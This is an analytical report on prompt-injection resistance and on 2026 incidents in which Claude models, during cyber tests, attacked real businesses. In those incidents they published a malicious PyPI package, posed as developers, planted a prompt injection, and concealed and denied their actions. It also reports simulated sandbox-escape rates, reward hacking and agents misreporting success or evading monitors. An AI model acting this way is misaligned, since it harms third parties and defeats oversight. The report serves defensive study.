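Testers measure resistance to prompt injection by planting hostile instructions in material that an agent reads and counting how often the agent carries them out. The results depend heavily on the setting. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The later figures in the table come from the system cards Anthropic publishes with its models, as reported by VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) for Fable 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may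 have solved browser-based prompt injection* for Opus 5.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Controlling a desktop, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Controlling a desktop, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
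| Opus 4.6 | Controlling a desktop, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, against attacks that adapt to the model | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% |

The rates have clearly fallen since Opus 4.8, the model before Opus 5, which had rates of 2.09% on the coding test and 5.5% on Gray Swan's. These figures are for superseded models, since Anthropic now sells Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for the intermediate versions, notes a further improvement against planted text. It also lists as a relative weakness that Mythos 5.1 too readily accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify, which an attacker might exploit.

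In an independent test, Khan copied Cline's repository and ran the same workflow with Opus 4.5, the model that resisted more than 95% of single attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. It followed the planted instruction in every test. Khan does not say how many tests there were, so this is not a proper rate, but the gap is striking. This is probably because the planted request resembled a routine step and the workflow had placed it among Claude's own instructions. A benchmark score therefore may not carry over to a company's own setup.

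### Why a low rate is not a security boundary

A security boundary, such as a file permission that stops a program from reading a file, holds no matter how many times someone tests it. But a model resists hidden instructions only with some probability, and attackers can try again with little effort.

Against Opus 4.5, the attacker's chance of success rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^10 = 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Repetition therefore helps the attacker less than this calculation predicts, perhaps because attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others.

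An attacker can also target many agents at once. At Opus 5's rate of 2% after fifteen attempts, someone who made fifteen attempts on each of a hundred similar agents would expect to compromise about two, and one may be enough if it can reach a publishing token. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described a 1% success rate for adaptive attacks on Anthropic's browser extension as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

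The reply from Anthropic's side is that nobody should rely on the model alone. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, says that attackers' success rate falls to about zero when Opus 5's own resistance is combined with probes for prompt injection and auto mode, in a remark quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*. If the layers fail independently, with 2% of attacks getting past the model and a classifier missing a tenth of those, only 0.2% would succeed. But an attack disguised as routine setup could fool both layers at once, and Jha and colleagues observe that most proposed defences depend on a model's judgement in this way.

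The low rates are more useful alongside limits that do not depend on a model, such as permissions fixed outside it. Without shell access, Cline's issue handler would have produced at worst a bad reply after a successful injection, and a more resistant model would have made that rare. Resistance also forces an attacker to make more attempts, which gives defenders more chances to notice the attack. At Cline, the unknown account opened and closed a series of test issues over several days, and the nightly release workflow began failing in an unusual way two weeks before the bad version appeared.

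## When Claude models acted on real systems during tests

The attacks described so far all began with an outsider who planted code or text. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed cases with no such attacker. In these cases, Claude models broke into strangers' systems or tried to deceive strangers while trying to finish a security test.

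The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of data (the flag). AI companies use them before releasing a model to find out how well it could attack real computers. The player gets a goal and some tools but no prescribed method, so some exploring is part of the exercise.

### The four incidents in Anthropic's tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began reviewing its own records two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic halted its cyber tests on the first day of the review, found three incidents by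 the second day, and published them on 30 July.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first search had missed a batch of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and is reviewing the incidents.

All four incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, an outside partner. The model was told in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and neither company knew. The prompts also didn't limit where the model could look for the flag. In each run, a single copy of the model worked for between 10 and 34 hours without a person taking part.

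Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real business with almost the same name. The model noted that the website was real but attacked it anyway, because it assumed that any system with the right name that it could reach from the exercise must be part of it. It downloaded every user's email address, collected users' chat histories and deleted an account. The attack ended when the business's server stopped responding.

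In three other runs of the same test, the model attacked the same business. Across the four runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In July, Anthropic considered this incident the most serious in impact of the three it had found by then.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its exercise that told the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it. Anthropic is unsure whether the test's designers intended this route. The registry was the real PyPI, which requires an account, and the model spent most of its roughly 1,900 actions trying to get one. At one stage it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency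 to pay for a phone number it needed to register. Early in the run it had reasoned that publishing to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the internet it was using was simulated.

The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies whose scanners install new packages to check them for malware. One scanner exposed its owner's credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package. The model was preparing another one when its session timed out.

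There were probably few victims because no real project used the package's name, so only scanners had a reason to install it. In this case the agent published the compromised package, whereas a company that deploys an agent will mostly worry about installing one.

In the other two incidents, the model lost its target. An internal research model, which Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5, was making progress until the test environment shut down the target machine after 24 hours, as configured. The model searched for the machine, scanning about 9,000 targets, and mistook neighbouring machines on the same network for other contestants' targets. It broke into one company's system with basic, well-known methods, downloaded files and left behind a script for controlling the machine remotely. Later it saw the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped.

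That was the only one of the seven runs that ended because the model recognised a real victim. In July Anthropic cautiously read it as a possible sign that newer models behave better. When Anthropic later replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so the original outcome may have been luck.

In January 2026, **an early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. The model recognized that the task had become impossible and tried to end the run, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command for doing so from working. It tried seven more times. It also kept looking for the flag and got into a third party's machine. There it found a password that gave it administrator rights, collected more credentials, loosened the system's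 settings and read one person's personal information. It stopped when it had used up its token budget, the amount of text that the test allowed it to process.

### How the incidents stayed hidden

None of the victims seems to have raised an alarm. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents, the earliest of which dated from April, and neither had noticed anything. The Opus 4.6 case went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic might not have looked for any of these incidents if OpenAI hadn't published first. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a company's agent has done no harm.

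After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside security testing. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. As of 9 September, the search had found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Because it relied on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by Claude models, it could have missed some cases, so it is better evidence that such incidents are rare than that no others exist.

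The first review's six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, are not a useful failure rate because the larger number counts runs in which the model *could* have obtained internet access. Many of those agents may never have come across an open connection or had any reason to use one. A more useful figure would be the share of agents that attacked outsiders once they could reach them, which cannot be calculated from these numbers.

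Anthropic also changed its account of the cause. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. In September it withdrew the claim that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation, and concluded that they had also read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Even so, Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened without the misconfiguration that left the environment improperly isolated.

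### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

AISI's incident took place during the institute's own tests from 25 to 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that this was standard in AISI's cyber testing at the time but no longer is. Willison (2026), a software developer who quoted the institute's technical report at length, was most surprised by the lack of any network sandboxing and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising".

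To compare two practice networks, AISI ran seven models on them for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, most of them in one long run by Mythos 5.

In that run, the agent searched the internet for terms related to the exercise and found a small open-source project on GitHub. According to Willison's description of the technical report, the agent appears to have mistaken the project for part of its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The agent decided to get malicious code into the project, which would be a supply-chain compromise of the kind that hit Nx and axios.

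The agent opened a pull request that it described as a crash fix, then endorsed the change from a second account, posing as another developer. It emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names and sent files through a transfer service. It also planted a prompt injection in a bug report, aimed at any coding agent the maintainers might use. An outsider had used the same method on Cline's agent.

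A GitHub user grew suspicious and tested the code from the bug report in an isolated container. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* adds that the code briefly gave the agent control inside the container, where it tried to maintain its access and looked for GitHub credentials. It found none, and AISI saw no evidence that it escaped the container. A user also warned publicly that the pull request contained malware, and a maintainer refused to merge it. The Record wrote that the agent had "planted malicious code in a real software project", which slightly overstates what happened, because the code was proposed but never merged.

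AISI discovered the unsanctioned activity on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began, when its security staff saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour of declaring an incident, the staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the agents as they worked.

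### Concealment and cooperation

In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions". This refers only to the four incidents in Irregular's environments. The assessment expressly excludes AISI's tests, in which Claude did attempt to conceal evidence of its actions at least once.

When the GitHub user called the pull request malicious, the agent denied it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent then replaced the malicious code with a new variant while claiming to have corrected an accident. It rewrote parts of the pull request's history and used its second account to vouch for the innocent explanation. Willison reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning in which it plans to delay the second account's comment by a few minutes so that the two accounts would not look coordinated.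 AISI adds that the agent considered taking on a new identity to continue.

It is harder to say what the agent thought it was doing. According to iTnews, its reasoning at one point read, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". Yet it went on treating the developers as characters in the exercise, for reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues mostly judge invalid. Lying to actors in an exercise might be acceptable, but the agent's belief that it was in one makes no difference to the maintainer, and it would hardly excuse a company whose agent did this to a supplier.

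The incidents also differ in how the agents dealt with each other. Anthropic found no attempt at coordination in its four cases, although Opus 4.7 found accounts on its victim's system that other runs had probably left. At AISI, one agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used this material. Chaos Labs gives an idea of the scale, with 145 repositories and 33 software releases created in one separate run. The agents were in separate sandboxes, but they could still share material over the open internet.

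### What the count of 19 can support

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. These counts are not a comparison of the two models. Most of the 17 came from one agent pursuing one project, so dividing that episode into actions slightly differently would change the total.

Counting runs gives a somewhat better comparison. Mythos 5 acted outside its authority in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The comparison is still flawed, because some agents picked up material that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent, and some runs had a faulty prompt that could have pushed any model towards breaking the rules. Järviniemi and colleagues list incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Google as well as Anthropic, so the problem is probably not unique to Claude.

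AISI has found no real-world harm, a finding it repeated in October (AISI, 2026). Anthropic says that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". Both can be right, since the maintainers had to deal with false identities and malicious code even though the attack failed. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), summarizing the technical report, writes that Mythos 5 did not capture the flag in any of the runs where it broke the rules. If so, breaking the rules did not help it complete the task.

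The institute says that some of the attempts came close to succeeding, and that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert human because there was no technical barrier to stop them. Many packages in an ordinary company's software come from projects with one or two maintainers, who may not have the time to be that careful.

### Which conditions a company might share

Both organisations rightly stress that these tests were unusual. But a company could easily reproduce some of the unusual conditions by accident, and a few are normal in companies.

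| Condition | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI's incident | A company's security deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Off | Off | On for public models, looser for some approved users |
| Instruction to attack | Yes | Yes | Only for work such as penetration tests |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Often open |
| Task the agent could finish | Two targets became unreachable | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed | Not always |
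| Limits stated in the prompt | None on where to look | No rule against deceiving people or acting on the open internet | Up to the operator |
| Real credentials at the start | None of Anthropic's sensitive systems within reach | Sandbox separate from AISI's other systems | Usually some |

The first two rows are the most reassuring. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in the first three incidents, and it considers such behaviour unlikely where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. An agent that updates a vulnerable package has no such instruction. (Anthropic's later simulations did find models probing the edges of their sandboxes in ordinary software tasks, so the instruction to attack isn't the whole explanation.)

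In a penetration test, by contrast, the company orders an attack and may use a Mythos model with loosened safeguards. These conditions are close to those of the model tests, except that the targets are real from the outset. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* repeats AISI's word "unprompted", which is fair for the fake identities and the phishing but easy to misread, because AISI had asked its agents to attack something. The agents chose the wrong target and methods that nobody had approved, and a penetration-testing agent could do the same.

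Open internet access is probably more common in companies than in test laboratories, partly because Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. A company can also repeat Irregular's mistake, for instance by telling an agent that it is in a staging environment (a copy used for trying out changes) when one of the configured addresses still leads to the live system. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a paper on containing such tests, argues that if nothing reliably enforces the scope and the network limits, the distinction between a simulated target and a real one may make little practical difference to the agent. Relying on an agent to notice that its operator has described the environment wrongly would be unwise.

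Security work routinely includes tasks that cannot be finished. A vulnerable package may have no fixed version yet, or a test may fail because someone else's server is down. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but it cautions that this does not explain everything, since some of its agents broke rules even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

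Some evidence suggests that letting a model give up helps. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working command for giving up and a promise that using it would carry no penalty. The model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When the replay began later, after the model had started generating questions about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. Such a command takes very little effort to provide, but the operator should check that it works, since the early Opus 4.6 used its own eight times without effect.

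Clear limits in the prompt should help too. Anthropic wrote in July that such limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. In its later experiments, however, a reminder to touch only the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the decision, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A rule given at the start of a ten-hour job may therefore have lost some of its effect by the time it matters.

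How the rule is written may also matter. AISI's agents had a list of systems that were out of bounds, and Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5, in a later experiment, cited the list as a reason to think the people it was targeting were not real. Because no list of exclusions can name everyone on the internet, it is safer to list the systems the agent may touch and rule out all others.

When a long job no longer fits in the model's context window, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, and the agent continues from there. In AISI's main run, the summary used words such as "persona" for real people, so later steps started from a description that presented the error as fact. Most long-running agents depend on such summaries, including agents that do defensive work, so a wrong guess about who owns a server could also end up recorded as fact.

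In one respect, the tests were milder than a company's deployment would be, because the agents began with little of value and had to find passwords or invent identities before they could do damage. In the PyPI case, this took Mythos 5 more than a thousand actions and left a long trail that a monitor could catch. An agent with an engineer's GitHub login and a publishing token could skip those steps, and its actions would appear in the logs under the name of someone authorized to take them.

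## How often current models exceed their authority

The incidents in these tests cannot show how often a Claude model would overstep in ordinary security work. Since July, Anthropic has run experiments on why the models behaved as they did and measured how often newer models do the same in simulations, but the evidence for the explanations is stronger than the evidence for the rates.

### From operational failure to biased reasoning

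In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to an operational failure, and its main evidence was the models' own written reasoning. By September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now named two faults in the models themselves, biased reasoning and recklessness, which fixing the network settings would not correct. Biased reasoning means reading evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is doing. Recklessness means pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Earlier models had shown both in milder forms. Claude Fable 5, for example, persuaded itself to engage in price-fixing in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical.

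The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5, which published the malicious package on PyPI. Anthropic's researchers showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system, so the model was able to tell that the internet was real. During the run, however, it clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions.

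Its answers also changed as the run went on. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. About 180 actions later, only around 15% did. The model admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read (27% against 13%). When it admitted a risk and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or cut back only 7% of the time.

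It is hard to say whether this is dishonest. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and its attempts to read the model's internal state gave only weak hints of unspoken doubt. Either way, an agent's explanation of why an action is safe gives an operator poor evidence that it is, particularly late in a long job.

### Changing one piece of evidence

Researchers can use resampling to find out what drives a model's decision. They cut off the record of a run just before an important action, change one thing the model had seen, and let the model continue from there. Because a model's output varies, they repeat this many times and compare how often the model takes the action with how often it does so from the unchanged record.

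Anthropic applied the method to the run in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real business with almost the same name as its fictional target. The figures show the share of replays in which the model acted against the business.

| What the researchers added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A domain registration record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 16.7% | 67% |
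| A notice on the business's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages would fit 48 replays in each row. If so, the first two totals differ by a single replay.

Proof that the business was real changed so little because the model already recognised it as real. When asked directly, it identified the company as real in 89% of its answers. But it also claimed authorisation in 75% of them, on the grounds that it could reach the site from the exercise and the name matched. In the replays, its reasoning raised the question of ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it did not.

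Mythos 5 reacted differently. When it was about to commit to its plan, hints that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it wrote that it was from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the hints. When the researchers added a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it.

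The method is imperfect because an edited record differs slightly from the original environment, and because each replay starts after the model has already made some of its mistakes, which may make it more likely to continue. Anthropic also used AI graders to classify most of the results. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, so the drop from 69% to 23% is more informative than either number alone.

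### What to write in the task instructions

Opus 4.7 noticed that a system belonged to someone else and carried on, so a company should not count on an agent to stop when it notices this. Statements about permission worked better, and a note from the operator worked better than a notice the model came across along the way. Opus 4.7 also assumed that being able to reach a system meant it had permission to use it, so the instructions should say that this is not the case, as well as list the permitted systems.

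The wording of a limit matters too. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to explain away signs that it does have access. For work in a staging environment, it is likewise better to forbid changes to any live system and tell the agent to stop if it can't tell whether a system is live.

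Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it. That isn't always possible in security work, so the instructions should include what to do if the task turns out to be impossible. For the dependency fix described at the start, the instructions could name the repository and the package registry, forbid changes to the publishing workflow, and require the agent to stop and report if no repaired version exists.

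Instructions are still not a reliable barrier. If the operator's note was tested in 48 replays, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Reminders also lose their effect quickly. In Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5, the share that stopped fell to 55% after a single further turn. A harness could repeat the limits just before risky steps, but Anthropic has not published a test of that.

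### Where the behaviour may come from

Anthropic has not found a single root cause, but it mainly suspects reward hacking during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. If a task is broken or its grading is easy to fool, the model can earn the reward by cheating, and it may learn to treat obstacles in general as things to get around. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as faulty setups and openings for cheating.

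Researchers tested the idea by training an Opus model on 80 environments known to be open to cheating. Anthropic then placed a model trained this way in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did so. This is good evidence that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but weaker evidence that it caused the real incidents, because the production models had far less of this training.

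Training on simulations may also have encouraged models to call things simulated. Many training tasks use mock websites, where "this isn't real" is correct. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used that reasoning to excuse something reckless, dishonest or destructive. In one case it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. A model that learns to assume a simulation when it is unsure will sometimes make the same assumption about a real system.

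A product decision also contributed. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included early versions of some tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish. The second version's training left those tasks out and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it despite slightly worse results on alignment tests. Anthropic now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. A company choosing or configuring an agent faces the same temptation, because an agent that stops to ask annoys its users every day, while the serious harm from one that carries on without asking is only occasional.

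### How often models overstepped in simulations

To compare models, Anthropic built new scenarios in which one AI model, the auditor, simulates the environment and tries to draw out bad behaviour from another, the target. The first scenario was a capture-the-flag exercise that the target could only solve by going outside its permitted scope. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the target faked an identity, planted a malicious package or similar trap, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. The other scenarios covered software engineering, data work and operations. They didn't tell the target to attack anything, but it could not finish the tasks without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

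| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in other coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Sandbox escapes have become much less common, with Mythos 5 as the exception to the trend. (A caption in Anthropic's assessment names Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt one, but the values in the chart put Sonnet 4.6 higher.)

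The results of the security exercise are less encouraging. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 clearly improved on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but both did worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This may be because more capable models get further in the exercise and so have more chances to do something severe. The gap between 31% and 33% could easily be due to chance in 150 runs.

Biased reasoning doesn't fully explain the 82% either. Anthropic scored it separately on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had a median score of 1, and Mythos 5 had 4. The older Opus and Sonnet models scored worse, between about 5 and 7, but still did much less harm than Mythos 5 in the exercise.

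### Why these are not deployment rates

The table's 31% figure for Opus 5 comes from tests in which the auditor was actively looking for misbehaviour and every task was impossible within the rules, so it does not estimate how often Opus 5 attacks someone in security jobs. The share of a company's tasks that go wrong depends on both how often such conditions arise and how the agent responds to them.

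Suppose one task in 1,000 is both impossible and unclear about permission, and the agent does something severe in 30% of those tasks. It would then take 3 severe actions per 10,000 tasks. If one task in ten met both conditions, perhaps because the company's test systems kept breaking, it would take 300. Anthropic says it does not know how often these conditions occur in deployment, and a company is unlikely to know either until it has kept records for a while.

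The models were also right that their surroundings were fake, and every harmful run involved some belief of that kind. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. A model that correctly spots a simulation might behave better in reality, but Mythos 5 also concluded that its surroundings were fake when it was using the real PyPI.

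The low figures need as much caution as the high ones. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in the coding tasks, but Anthropic also tested it in replays of a real incident, restarting the internal research model's run at the moment when that model had recognised a real company. Mythos 5.1 backed off in only about 14% of these replays, the best result of any model tested. In replays from an earlier point in the same run, just before the attack on neighbouring machines, Opus 5 almost always went ahead, while the much older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. A drawback of these replays is that each model inherits another model's bad decisions, but an agent that takes over a half-finished job could be in a similar position.

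### Evidence from more ordinary work

Real coding sessions are a better guide to everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 of them. It found severe cases of evading a monitor in around 2% of sessions, and severe cases of misreporting success in another 2% or so. Agents merged pull requests into the main code without authorisation, falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, and quietly disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't.

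At that rate, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a month would have about 20 severe cases of each kind. The figure is only a rough guide for security work with a current Claude model, because the sessions were for general coding and Zhang published the results in August, before the latest models were released. Still, an unauthorised merge would skip the human review that the dependency fix relies on.

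Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) adds cases from the company's own tests and daily work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide.

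Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cyber incidents. That seems fair, but the link-shortening case should worry anyone who plans to confine an agent with a list of permitted web addresses. The agent met a restriction and looked for an equivalent route that the restriction did not cover, even though no attacker was involved. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, apparently because it did not want to depend on the models' restraint while it worked on the problem.

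The report of 9 October gives examples but no rate. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's catalogue of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, also gives no rate. It lists 44 cases so far, 25 of which combine overreach with deception. Nobody has counted the tasks in which nothing went wrong, so the catalogue can help a company decide what to guard against but can't show how often such incidents happen.

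### Are newer models safer?

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox and found that it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is large, but these rates should not be compared directly with those for the sandbox scenario in the table above, which was a different test.

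The improvement also has a plausible cause, which is more training on tasks that teach appropriate limits. When Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more of these tasks, its median score for biased reasoning fell from 6 to 2. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same starting point without the extra tasks, scored 4. Anthropic has since expanded this kind of training, so newer models have probably improved at least somewhat.

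The main objection is that newer models are more likely to suspect they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves well because it thinks someone is checking, its test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave on a company's servers.

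Other figures are meant to measure how often models act on a suspicion that they are being tested, not just how often they have one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes these figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal state to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

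A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse than it would in real use. In Anthropic's own simulations, the models did harm only when they thought the situation was fake, so suspicion probably made the results look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found something similar at OpenAI, where all six models they studied made worse decisions in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A false description of the purpose pushed the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

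A model that suspects a test may act more carefully than usual, or it may act carelessly because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. Either reaction makes the test weaker evidence, so the 3.1% figure could be too low or too high. A company's own practice systems may raise the same suspicion, since they tend to have invented names and fake data. If a staging server holds a working credential, an agent that assumes the server isn't real could do real damage.

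Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a particular set of tests. The company's earlier tests gave no warning of the behaviour in the summer's incidents because none of them combined mixed evidence about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

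*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside review written for METR, addresses a narrower question: whether Anthropic was right to claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim is right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

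The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. Even if the risk of catastrophe is low, agents could still cause many smaller problems, such as misusing one company's publishing token. Limited capability also becomes less reassuring as models improve. Anthropic has released Mythos 5.2 since July, and a more capable model that exceeds its authority just as rarely could do more harm each time.

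METR's separate investigation of the summer's incidents should be more thorough. Under the agreement Anthropic announced in September, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers were also getting employee-level access to internal systems. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of early December, METR does not appear to have published any findings.

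## Limiting the agent's credentials and permissions

An agent does not always follow written instructions, but a company can more reliably control what the agent is able to do. Under the rule of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its current task needs. This limits the damage from a compromised package, a planted instruction or the model's own poor judgement.
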